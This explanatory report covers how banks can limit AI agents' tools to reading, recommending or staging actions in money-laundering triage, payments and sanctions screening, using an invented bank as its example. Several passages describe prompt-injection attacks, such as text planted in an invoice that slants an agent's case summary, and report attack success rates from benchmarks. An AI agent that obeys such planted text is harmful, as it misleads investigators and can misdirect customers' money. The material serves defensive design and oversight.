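# Read-only and recommendation-only tools for AI agents that handle financial transactions

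## How alerts and payments are handled, and where an agent's tools fit

Banks and payment firms have begun to use AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that an agent may call, such as a database lookup or a payment instruction. A read-only tool returns information and cannot change the bank's accounts, payments or case files. A recommendation-only tool records a proposed outcome, which has no effect until a person adopts it. Other tools act directly, for example by closing a money-laundering case or sending a customer's money to another bank. An agent's tools determine how much of the staff's work it can do and how much damage it can cause if it makes a mistake or someone manipulates it.

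### Agents and their tools

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that work on a person's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The model starts with a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. It produces text that names one tool and fills in the arguments, for example a request for the last 90 days of transactions on one account. Ordinary software reads that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then makes another call or gives a final answer, which ends the loop.

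The model only produces text. The surrounding software moves money by carrying out the model's calls, and it can carry out only calls it has functions for. An agent without a payment tool can write "payment sent", but no money leaves the account, whatever input the model receives. Instructing the agent not to make payments gives much weaker protection. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, training a model never to do something guarantees this only with some probability, which varies with the input.

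However, the limit is only as narrow as the functions the agent can call. The European Financial Services Round Table's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer-service agent with a refund tool, which an attacker manipulates into sending a large transfer to an outside account. A refund tool that accepts any payee and any amount is a payment tool. General-purpose tools can allow even more. An agent using a web browser that is logged in to the payment system can do anything the login allows. The limit also covers only direct action, since an agent that can only look things up may still mislead the analyst who reads its summary.

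### How many firms use agents

The most recent broad survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covered 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% said they were at least piloting agentic AI, which the report defines as systems that pursue a goal through several steps and select and call tools along the way, and 23% had moved beyond pilots. Fintechs were more likely than traditional firms to be at least piloting it (57% against 45%), but only slightly more likely to have moved beyond pilots (25% against 23%).

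The firms behind these numbers chose whether to take part and rated themselves, and more than a third had around 50 employees or fewer, so the totals are a poor guide to large banks. The Cambridge Centre also cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia that found 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production, close to the 23%, though Nvidia has an interest in high numbers. Neither figure separates firms whose agents summarise case files from firms whose agents send payments.

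The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes how agents and related tools are used in a June consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It reports that some medium and large institutions use generative AI in financial-crime investigations to combine information from several sources and write the investigative narrative. These tools read and draft, but regulators expect agents to do more. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority sees firms moving from experiments to deployment, and that its main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or invest.

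### From alert to closure or report

Aldmoor is an invented mid-sized bank whose monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a month, each flagging a transaction or customer that may need investigation. Of these, 500 are truly suspicious, meaning that a careful investigator with all the facts would report them, but the staff don't know which 500. If a first look took 20 minutes, the month's alerts would need about 3,300 hours, the full-time work of more than twenty people, so Aldmoor would like an agent to help. But an agent that closed every alert unread would be right 95% of the time and still miss all 500 suspicious ones, so overall accuracy is close to useless for judging an agent.

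One of the alerts is about a landscaping company. In three weeks it has made eleven cash deposits of just under $10,000 each and wired most of the money to a company abroad.

1. Alert. The software matches the deposits against a rule for repeated cash payments below a threshold. The compliance manager who owns the rules is accountable for what they catch and what they let through.
2. Triage. An analyst checks whether the match is real, whether the bank has already explained the pattern, and how urgent it is. The analyst closes plain false alarms with a reason and passes on the rest, and is accountable for that judgement. A team leader re-checks a sample.
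3. Investigation. An investigator opens a case and gathers the company's stated business, its expected turnover, earlier alerts, the full account history and any outside news. Here the deposits come to three times the turnover the company declared, and the foreign company is two months old. The investigator is accountable for a complete and accurate file.
4. Decision. The investigator recommends an outcome and a senior investigator or the bank's reporting officer decides. The person who decides is accountable, even if the file made the answer look obvious.
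5. Closure or report. Case closure records the decision that the case needs no further action. Otherwise the reporting officer files a suspicious activity report, the confidential report to the authorities, under a legal duty that in some countries falls on that officer in person as well as on the firm.

Job titles vary, and at small firms one person holds several of these roles. An agent could take part at any step. It can gather material for the investigation using only lookups, but to close alerts at triage it needs a tool that changes the record.

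### From payment preparation to settlement

Payments follow a shorter path. Suppose Aldmoor owes a supplier $48,000.

1. Preparation. A clerk, the "maker", enters the payee, account number, amount and date from the invoice, and is accountable for their accuracy.
2. Approval. A colleague, the "checker", compares the entry with the invoice and approves or rejects it. The checker is accountable for the approval, which is worth little if the checker looks only at the maker's screen.
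3. Release. The payments team sends the approved instruction to the payment system, after software has checked the balance, the sanctions lists and any limits. The head of payment operations is accountable for sending only what a checker has approved. At many firms the checker's click also triggers the release, and the two steps become one.
4. Settlement. The payment system moves the money between the two banks, often across their accounts at the central bank, and after that Aldmoor may be unable to get it back. The system's operator is accountable for the processing, and Aldmoor for reconciling its own books.

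The supplier's account number usually comes from a stored record. Anyone who can change that record can redirect the $48,000 even if the maker and checker both do their jobs correctly. A careful bank therefore treats a change of payee details as a separate transaction that a second person must approve.

A person remains accountable when a firm puts an agent into one of these steps. The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper states that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even where machines do most of the monitoring. It also suggested adapting staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board dropped that idea from its final guidance of 15 October 2026 and now wants firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans". The change also seems right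 for accountability, because an agent, unlike an employee, cannot answer for a decision or lose a job over it. If Aldmoor's agent wrongly closes the landscaping alert, the manager who gave it the closing tool and anyone who approved the closure must answer for it.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Under the rule of least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It limits the damage an accident or an attack can do, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

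For an agent, the rule applies to each tool and its arguments. Aldmoor's triage agent needs to read transactions, but only those of the customer named in the alert and perhaps of the accounts on the other side of those transactions. The European Financial Services Round Table gives an insurance example, also imagined, in which a claims agent pulls medical records unrelated to the claim to improve its reasoning. This breaches the customer's privacy even though nothing in the insurer's files changes.

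Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to older programs. An ordinary app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a general-purpose agent's needs depend on the task, which nobody knows until the user types it. In their example, an agent asked to comment on an item in a software project needs write access to one comment box, but if it is then asked to summarise the same item, it needs no write access. Least privilege is easier to apply to a bank's alert queue because the task repeats thousands of times in the same form. Aldmoor can therefore fix the tool list in advance and let the case number determine which customer the agent may look up.

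The list still needs revisiting. Agents' capabilities can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools", according to the Board's final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or program may both prepare and approve the same transaction. In payments it is called maker-checker, or "four eyes". A thief then needs an accomplice, and a typing error goes through only if two people miss it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a closely related principle, separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, as with a bank's safe-deposit boxes.

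An agent can satisfy least privilege and still break separation of duties. If Aldmoor defines the agent's job as "pay supplier invoices", the agent needs tools for both preparing and releasing payments, so it has no unnecessary access. The bank therefore has to examine combinations of tools as well as single ones. Splitting the job between two agents may not help much. If both run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, whatever deceives the agent preparing the payment may well deceive the one checking it. Separation of duties also fails when a clerk tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it, because no second person has reviewed the payment.

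### The ladder of authority

Aldmoor is considering thirteen tools. They fall on a ladder of five rungs, and each rung adds something to the one below.

- Read: the agent obtains information, which it may then misread or disclose.
- Recommend: the agent also puts a proposed outcome on file, which can sway a person but does nothing unless someone adopts it.
- Stage: the agent prepares an action in full, so that a person needs only to release it.
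- Act after approval: the agent itself makes the call that carries out the action, and software holds the call at an approval gate until an authorised person agrees.
- Act alone: the call takes effect at once, within whatever limits the software enforces, and a person learns of it afterwards or never.

| Tool | What a call does | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer profile | Returns identity, stated business and past alerts | Read |
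| Read transactions | Returns account history | Read |
| Check sanctions list | Returns possible name matches | Read |
| Search outside news | Returns press reports on a name | Read |
| Write case note | Adds text to the case file | Recommend |
| Recommend outcome | Records "close" or "report" as a proposal | Recommend |
| Draft report | Fills in a suspicious activity report without filing it | Stage |
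| Prepare payment | Fills in a payment without releasing it | Stage |
| Close alert | Ends the alert with no further action | Act after approval, or alone |
| File report | Sends the report to the authorities | Act after approval, or alone |
| Place hold | Stops a customer from using money | Act after approval, or alone |
| Change payee details | Alters where later payments go | Act after approval, or alone |
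| Release payment | Sends money for settlement | Act after approval, or alone |

The case note tool is hard to classify. Adding a note decides nothing, but it changes the case file, which is a system of record (the authoritative store whose contents have legal effect). Aldmoor puts the tool on the recommend rung on condition that each note carries the agent's name and cannot overwrite anyone else's.

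For the last five tools, the rung depends on the grant as well as the function. A grant is the permission for one agent to call one tool, with any limits attached. The Financial Stability Board's consultation paper lists human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value among its controls on agents. With a threshold of $1,000, the same release tool acts after approval on the supplier's $48,000 and acts alone on a $900 refund. According to CNA, the Board asks firms in its final guidance to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. A trigger could therefore be something other than the amount, such as a new payee.

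The consultation paper also suggests keeping agents away from payment systems altogether, so that a person has to execute the payment. That puts the agent on the stage rung. Staging and acting after approval can look identical to the person who clicks "approve", but they fail differently. If an agent that can only stage has a fault, the payment waits, because the agent cannot release it. An agent that acts after approval has the release tool, so a badly configured approval gate can let it send the payment without approval.

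An agent on a low rung can still have a large effect. The consultation paper describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The agent is recommendation-only, because the bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect. It has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025, though a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the agent's share of that fall. The bank processes millions of payments a day, and one approved rule can affect many of them, so one careless approval could do more harm than a wrong decision on any one of Aldmoor's alerts.

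## Read-only tools

Aldmoor's lowest tier has four tools: the customer profile, the transaction history, the sanctions check and the news search. A bank will tend to grant tools like these first and examine them least because they only return information. But a lookup can trigger a change elsewhere, and even an agent that cannot change anything can leak what it reads or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

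### What counts as read-only

A tool is read-only if no call to it, with any arguments it accepts, can change a system of record. This includes changes that other software makes in response to the call, and changes to records that belong to someone else, such as a credit bureau. The only exception is the access log. Aldmoor should log every lookup, so counting log entries as changes would leave it with no read-only tools.

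People call a tool read-only because its description labels it that way, because its interface offers no way to request a change, or because its login lacks write permission. These three restrictions give very different levels of protection.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools, a server offers tools and a client, the software around the model, lists and calls them. A tool's definition can include labels called annotations. "readOnlyHint" marks a tool that does not modify its environment, and "destructiveHint" marks a tool that may delete or overwrite things rather than only add to them. In a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's maintainers explain that, by default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations writes and that its writes are destructive. They add that many servers ship without annotations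 and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Clients mostly use the label to decide whether to skip a confirmation prompt, so a false label can also remove a person's chance to catch the problem. Aldmoor can trust the servers it builds itself, but honest developers also make labeling mistakes. For example, if someone adds a write to a lookup function, the read-only label doesn't update automatically. The protocol's maintainers recommend relying on enforced controls, such as sandboxes and network rules, for guarantees.

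A restricted interface is better because it gives the agent no way to request a change. Aldmoor's "read transactions" tool, for example, accepts a case number and a date range and runs one fixed query. However, if the login used for the query has write access, a bug in the tool could still change data.

The database rejects any change attempted with a read-only credential, regardless of what the model requests or what mistakes the tool's code contains. An administrator can check this by logging in with the credential and trying to write. However, the credential may still allow the agent to read every customer's account. Aldmoor therefore needs the restricted interface to control what the agent sees and the credential to guarantee that the agent can't change anything.

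### Hard cases

A credit check for a loan application is not read-only, even though the agent only requests a customer's score and list of debts. The check usually leaves a mark on the customer's file at the credit bureau, which is a system of record. Other lenders can see the mark and may count it against the customer. Many bureaus also offer a "soft" check, which leaves a mark that other lenders cannot see. A soft check counts as read-only because the mark doesn't affect anyone's lending decision, but the customer can often see it, which matters if the bank is investigating them.

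A general database query tool accepts any command in SQL, the language most databases use, including commands that write data. The MCP specification includes such a tool among its examples. Whether the tool is read-only depends on the permissions of the login it uses, and even a login with only read permission may not prevent writes. In some databases, a query can call a stored function that runs with its owner's permissions and writes data for the caller. Pointing the tool at a separate copy of the data avoids this problem, but the copy is slightly out of date.

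Lookups that trigger a workflow are the easiest to miss. If Aldmoor's sanctions check calls the same service that screens live payments, and that service freezes an account whenever a name matches closely enough, a lookup by the agent can cut off a customer's access to their money. The tool then belongs beside "place hold" on the ladder, although nobody meant to give the agent that power. Aldmoor can look for such triggers by making test calls and comparing its records before and after. A few tests will miss a trigger that fires only on rare inputs, so someone also has to check how the bank has configured the service behind the tool.

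The news search is read-only because it changes no records, but it reveals to an outside company that a bank is interested in a particular name. "Read-only" describes only what a tool can change, so it makes sense that MCP has a separate annotation, "openWorldHint", for tools that deal with outside parties.

### What can go wrong without write access

Read-only tools can still expose a bank's customer data. If another company hosts the model, every tool result goes to that company. An agent may copy a customer's medical payments into a summary that staff without access to the account can read. The arguments of a tool call can also leak, because MCP lets a server's developer choose arguments to be copied into the headers of a web request, where network equipment along the way can read them. The specification warns developers not to do this with personal data.

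A more specific danger is revealing that a suspicious activity report exists. In many countries it is a crime to tell customers that the bank has reported them, because they could move the money or destroy evidence. An agent can reveal a report without quoting it. Suppose Aldmoor's customer-service agent uses the same profile tool as the triage agent, and the tool returns past alerts and reports. The owner of the landscaping company asks why a wire is late, and the agent mentions a compliance review. Refusing to answer can also reveal a report, if the agent refuses only when there is one. The customer-service agent should never receive past alerts and reports, so that its answers are the same whether or not a report exists.

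The third danger is that prompt injection could corrupt the agent's investigation. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that it wrongly treats as an instruction. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's. A bank cannot keep strangers' text out of what the agent reads, because anyone who sends a payment can usually attach a short reference, and the landscaping company writes its own invoices.

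One of those invoices might contain text written for the bank's software, claiming that someone has already reviewed the cash deposits. The triage agent might then skip the comparison with declared turnover, or leave the two-month-old foreign company out of its summary. The bank's records would be intact and no data would have leaked, but the analyst would receive a file that suggests closing the case. The analyst would probably notice the odd text if they opened the invoice, but would not see it if they read only the summary.

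### Private data, untrusted text and an outward channel

An attacker can steal data through an agent that meets all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta": it has access to private data, it reads text that the attacker can influence, and it has some way to send information out. The attacker can then use that text to instruct the agent to fetch the data and send it. If any one condition is missing, the theft fails.

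The outward channel is often hard to spot. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can serve as one, including a tool that loads an image or shows a link for someone to click, because the web address can contain the stolen data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule that an agent should have at most two of the three properties within one session (one continuous run of text in the model's input). If the job needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example through human approval. Meta also widens the third property to include changing state, so an agent that reads private data and strangers' text and can release payments breaks the rule even if it can't contact anyone.

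| Aldmoor's tool | Private data | Untrusted text | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer profile | Yes | Some, since customers supply parts of it | No |
| Read transactions | Yes | Yes, in payment references | No |
| Check sanctions list | Little | Little | Only if an outside company runs the check |
| Search outside news | No | Yes, in the articles | Yes, in the search terms |

An agent with all four tools has all three properties, while one with only the first three tools has two, provided the sanctions list is stored on Aldmoor's own computers. As with separation of duties, the bank has to assess the tools in combination. The Model Context Protocol maintainers make the same point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on what else the agent can use in that session.

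The risk also depends on where the outward channel can send data. A search tool tied to one news archive sends its search terms only to the archive's owner, but a tool that opens any web address can send data straight to an attacker. Aldmoor should also check where the agent's own writing ends up. If the case system loads images that a case note refers to, the note tool is also an outward channel.

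An agent that passes the test can still mislead an investigation. Meta says its rule does not cover agents' mistakes or misinformation in their answers. The triage agent with three tools satisfies the rule but can still write the misleading summary of the landscaping company. This is a large gap for an agent whose main product is a summary.

### How often injected text succeeds

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a simulated environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. Testers give the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and plant text with a different goal in the material it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that goal. According to *SecOPD* (2026), AgentDojo has 949 pairs of a user task and an attack, 144 of them in banking. The banking agent can send money, so the tests measure hijacked payments, not slanted summaries. They are an indirect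 guide to the risk in an investigation, where the agent might obey the planted text just by leaving out a fact.

Recent models mostly resist AgentDojo's standard attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 banking pairs with no added defence, and neither carried out the attacker's goal in any pair. With so few pairs, an agent that obeyed one injection in ten would still have about a 12% chance of obeying none.

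An agent can also pass a security test because it did very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but in the logs the model often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The testers then told it to proceed without asking for clarification, so that it would act on vague requests too. A bank that pushes its agent to finish more cases without help may also remove some protection without realizing it.

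Results depend on the kind of text the attacker uses. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) planted text in a transaction record and counted how often the model issued the harmful call. Plain commands worked at most 0.1% of the time on every model except one small one. But text that made the action depend on a trigger succeeded at financial fraud between 0% and 42% of the time, depending on the model.

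In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that adapts. A second language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, based only on how often each version succeeded. The results pool AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let 28% of the adapted ones through. PIGuard and a similar filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger models do better, but the comparison is a reason not to trust a defence tested only on fixed text.

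The same experiments suggest that agents are especially vulnerable during investigations. Without any defence, the standard attack succeeded on 43% of tasks where the user specified the action and all its details, and on 88% where the user left the choice of action to the material the agent read. A request to investigate an alert and propose an outcome is much closer to the second kind. Ma and colleagues also give some direct support for read-only grants. Two defences, Progent and DRIFT, limit the agent to tools that fit the request, and for many of the tasks that left the choice of action open, they allowed only read-only tools. Attack success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task, because the agent usually could not make the attacker's payment, however the text was worded.

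*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to compliance work. It tested ten models with 856 attacks each, in 31 simulated financial workplaces with databases the agent can change. In the compliance and money-laundering scenarios, between 11.5% and 52.1% of attacks succeeded. The two most resistant models, both from Anthropic, did worse in these scenarios than in any other category. However, the attacks came as user requests, and at Aldmoor only staff send requests to the triage agent. The figures are therefore more relevant to a customer-facing agent or a dishonest employee than to text hidden in an invoice.

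Yang and colleagues also tested guard models, which screen requests for attacks. The best of them, Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 30% of legitimate requests. If that false-alarm rate held for Aldmoor's 10,000 alerts, staff would also have to handle about 3,000 false warnings a month.

In *FraudBench* (2026), four banking agents each withstood six to eight of nine prompt-injection tasks, but only one or two of nine tasks involving money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts. These preliminary results come from a single run judged by another language model. They suggest that an agent may be easier to fool with a plausible customer than with planted instructions.

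The largest test, which was not specific to finance, was a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Even the lowest rate is a concern when an attacker can easily try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker using 200 payment references would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist all similar ones, but a company that makes hundreds of payments a year has many chances to vary the wording.

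### Limiting what the agent reads

No model resists every prompt injection, so Aldmoor has to limit what a misled agent could access or reveal. Each limit also restricts the investigation.

Per-case access lets the agent read only the records of the customer named in its case. It works only if the server ignores any customer number the model supplies. The MCP specification similarly advises that when a model carries an identifier from one call to the next, the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call, because knowing the identifier doesn't prove that the caller is authorised. Per-case access also makes money laundering harder to detect, because it often involves several customers. If Aldmoor lets the agent see accounts one step away, the agent can see that the landscaping company paid two other firms, but not that those two firms pay each other. The case then has to wait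 until someone approves a wider search.

Field masking hides parts of a record. Replacing an account number with the same made-up code every time it appears keeps most patterns visible. Hiding addresses and phone numbers removes more evidence, since a shared phone number may be the only link between two companies that claim to be unrelated. Hiding earlier suspicious activity reports protects their secrecy, but it also removes a strong reason for the triage agent to look harder. Aldmoor might show them to the triage agent and withhold them from every agent that talks to customers. Masking payment references would block the easiest route for injected text, but it would also hide evidence worth investigating, such as eleven payments with the same invoice number.

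Query limits cap how many lookups an agent can make or how many records it gets back. The MCP specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls, and Aldmoor could add a cap for each case. With a cap of 30 lookups of other customers, a misled agent exposes at most 30 of them. But complicated cases are more likely to reach the cap, and a launderer could deliberately push a case over it by spreading money across hundreds of small payments. An agent that reaches the cap should therefore hand the case to an investigator rather than propose an outcome from an incomplete history.

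The last choice is to use separate agents for outside search and customer data. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long-lived agent that holds the user's data and never deals with outsiders directly. For each task, a short-lived agent receives only the data it needs, contacts outsiders and then shuts down. Software between the short-lived agent and the outside world turns incoming text into fixed fields. At Aldmoor, the search agent would receive the landscaping company's name and town and return the date, publisher and category of allegation for each article, so the agent that reads the accounts would never see the articles.

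Separation fails if the two agents can exchange messages freely. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent with few permissions can get a more powerful one to act for it by sending it a message. Aldmoor's search agent should therefore only fill in a form, although the form loses information. "Fraud charge, 2024" may leave out that the court dismissed the charge, and without a date of birth the search agent will confuse people who share a name. An investigator then has to open the articles to resolve these problems. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an existing system that isolates tools by giving each its own model. It completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. They were comparing it with their own system, which completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent, so the 34% is a reason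 for Aldmoor to test its own split on old cases before relying on it.

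## Tools that recommend, draft or stage an action

Lookups alone save Aldmoor's analysts little time, because someone still has to turn the results into a decision, a report or a payment. The bank's next tools let the agent prepare that output. Nothing takes effect until a person acts, but the amount of work left for that person varies widely.

### Decide, edit or release

- A recommendation is a proposed outcome, and a person must still decide. If the agent records "close" as its proposal, the alert stays open until an analyst chooses an outcome and enters it.
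- A draft is unfinished text or an unfinished form, and a person must still edit it. An investigator who receives a draft report has to correct it, complete it and adopt the wording as their own.
- A staged action is complete, and a person must only release it. Aldmoor's "prepare payment" tool fills in the payee, account, amount and date, so one click sends the money.

A draft counts as a staged action if someone could send it unchanged. Aldmoor's "draft report" tool fills in the whole suspicious activity report, so it stages an action. If the software blocked filing until the reporting officer had written the conclusion, the tool would only be drafting.

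Because a tool's name doesn't show which kind it is, Aldmoor has to check what happens to the tool's output if nobody acts on it, and how little a person has to do to put that output into effect.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agent sorts the month's 10,000 alerts from most to least suspicious, and the analysts have time for 8,000. Nobody opens the last 2,000, so ranking an alert that low has the same effect as closing it, with no reason on file and nobody accountable. A random order would leave about 100 of the 500 suspicious alerts in that group. A good ranking would leave far fewer, but Aldmoor can't know how many unless someone checks. If analysts opened 200 of the 2,000 at random and found two suspicious ones, there would be roughly 20 in the whole group. Unless analysts eventually open every alert, the bank should treat the ranking as a tool that closes alerts, not as a recommendation.

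A pre-selected "close" button turns a recommendation into a staged closure. The analyst's screen opens with the outcome chosen and the reason filled in, and one click completes the closure. This matters because reviewers tend to agree with what a system proposes. Aldmoor can turn the staged closure back into a recommendation by leaving the outcome and reason blank and requiring the analyst to fill them in.

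Sometimes another program acts on the recommendation. If Aldmoor's case system closes every alert that the agent marks "close" with high confidence, the agent is closing those alerts without human review. Someone could add that rule to the case system long after the bank approved the agent's tools, without changing the agent's own permissions.

A system that uses a second model to check the first can still act without human review. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes an experiment in finding duplicate entries across sanctions lists. One model decides whether two entries match, another looks for reasons to doubt that decision, and the pair goes back to manual review if the models disagree. If their agreement is enough to merge the entries, the models have taken an action rather than recommended one.

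Case notes take longer to cause problems. If an agent writes that a customer's cash deposits are seasonal, the note has no immediate effect, but another investigator may read it six months later as an established fact and skip the check. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which examines language models in policing, warns that invented details can influence the direction of an investigation. It recommends that police keep any draft containing an invented detail, even if someone corrects it before the statement is final.

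Agents can also use each other's notes. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system for triaging money-laundering alerts that can retrieve similar past cases and investigators' notes as evidence. In a system like that, one agent could cite another agent's guess as evidence. Aldmoor should therefore mark every agent note as unconfirmed until a named person has checked it against the records, and stop agents from citing unconfirmed notes.

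### The FIS AML Investigations Agent

FIS, a US company that supplies banks with their core software, announced an anti-money-laundering (AML) agent with Anthropic in May 2026. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude models, and at the time FIS was developing it with BMO and Amalgamated Bank. According to The Paypers (2026), a payments news outlet, the agent has been on sale to any US bank since October 2026, and Amalgamated is now deploying it.

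The agent compares an alert with the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour, then assembles the evidence and explains its reasoning to the analyst. FIS wants it to distinguish, for example, a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits that someone deliberately keeps below the federal reporting threshold. Each statement links to its source record, document or cheque image. All outputs are recommendations, and an analyst must explicitly confirm every closure. A log records the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision.

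The confirmation rule prevents automatic closure but would still allow a pre-selected "close" button. A bank that buys the agent should check the analyst's screen to see whether the tool recommends closures or stages them.

Amalgamated projects that the agent will cut the time for a first review of an alert by more than 90%, for a deeper investigation by about 98%, and for writing a report's narrative by more than 80%. The bank estimated these figures by comparing its current workflow with what it expects the agent to do, not by measuring live use.

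The 98% figure looks especially optimistic. The Paypers cites research by AnChain.AI, an analytics company, that analysts spend 40% to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If that holds at Amalgamated, an agent that did all the assembling would save at most 60%, and the rest of the saving would have to come from reading, weighing and writing. A 98% cut would leave the analyst six minutes of a five-hour investigation to check the evidence and make the decision.

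### Evidence on report drafting and investigation time

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on writing the narrative of a suspicious activity report, the part that explains who did what, when and how. They first gave case data directly to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases, but in cases with several subjects and long transaction histories, the models invented transactions and contacts. Checking and correcting those drafts took up all the time the models had saved.

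In Naik and colleagues' system, software masks confidential details before any text goes to an outside model. One component identifies the likely type of crime, specialised agents examine matters such as transactions, locations and messages, and another agent writes the narrative from their findings. A separate agent checks the text, and then an investigator edits it. The researchers deliberately avoided an "approve-and-go" design, so the system produces drafts rather than staged reports.

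Six investigators from one fintech company rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert these scores into drafts that are 70% complete and a time saving of about 61%. However, the 61% is only the efficiency rating divided by five, and 3.06 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. The rating is also the investigators' opinion of the time saved. The study did not measure times or include a control group.

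Component scores ranged from 5.00 for spotting unusual locations down to 3.50 for analysing transactions, the skill most important for handling an alert like the landscaping company's. The ratings are reasonable evidence that experienced investigators can use such drafts as a starting point, but they don't measure time saved.

The consultancy McKinsey estimated in October 2026 that agents could reduce the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations by 30% to 50%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey also said it had seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, and that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists.

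McKinsey advises banks on projects like these, so it has a commercial interest in high figures, and the banks it describes may be its most successful clients. Even so, a saving of 40% is less than half of what Amalgamated projects and about what a bank would gain if agents took over most of the data gathering. McKinsey's earlier article *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* put the productivity gain from tools that only support investigators at 15% to 20%. McKinsey expects that, to achieve the newer figures, banks may need to devote 30% to 50% of their agents to quality assurance and traceability.

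The completeness result shows only that an agent is good at filling in every item on a checklist. A report can have every field filled in and still leave out an important account if nobody thought to put it on the checklist.

### Evidence from sanctions screening

Sanctions screening is easier to measure than anti-money-laundering work, because a customer either is the person on the list or isn't. Banks usually compare names with fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are. It produces many false alarms, which analysts clear by hand.

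Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested whether language models do better. Both work at the US Federal Reserve Board, but the paper gives their own views. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and made 2,756 pairs by matching each with four alternatives: an identical string, a harmless variation, a deceptively similar but different string, and an unrelated one. Models from four developers scored each pair from 0 to 100.

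On average across the matching thresholds, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and found 11% more true matches than the best fuzzy method. But they were more than 10,000 times slower. Allen and Hatfield reduced the running time by 45%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by sending only the uncertain pairs to a language model.

A bank shouldn't expect the same gains on its own alerts. GPT-4o, another language model, generated the difficult variations, and the test left out individual people's names. All the names and addresses came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet. Allen and Hatfield also compared isolated pairs, but a bank has to screen each customer against whole lists.

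*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a follow-up that addresses part of this gap, is a public benchmark built from real sanctions data. Language models beat a rule-based matcher on it, but they had trouble with names transliterated from other scripts and often treated a one-day difference in dates as proof of a different person.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tests a task closer to an analyst's job. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, created 12,200 artificial customer records. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists, some with altered spellings or slightly wrong dates of birth. Three models that a bank can run on its own computers read each alert along with a written policy, which allowed them to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that, for these alerts,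 cleared a customer only if the date of birth conflicted with the list.

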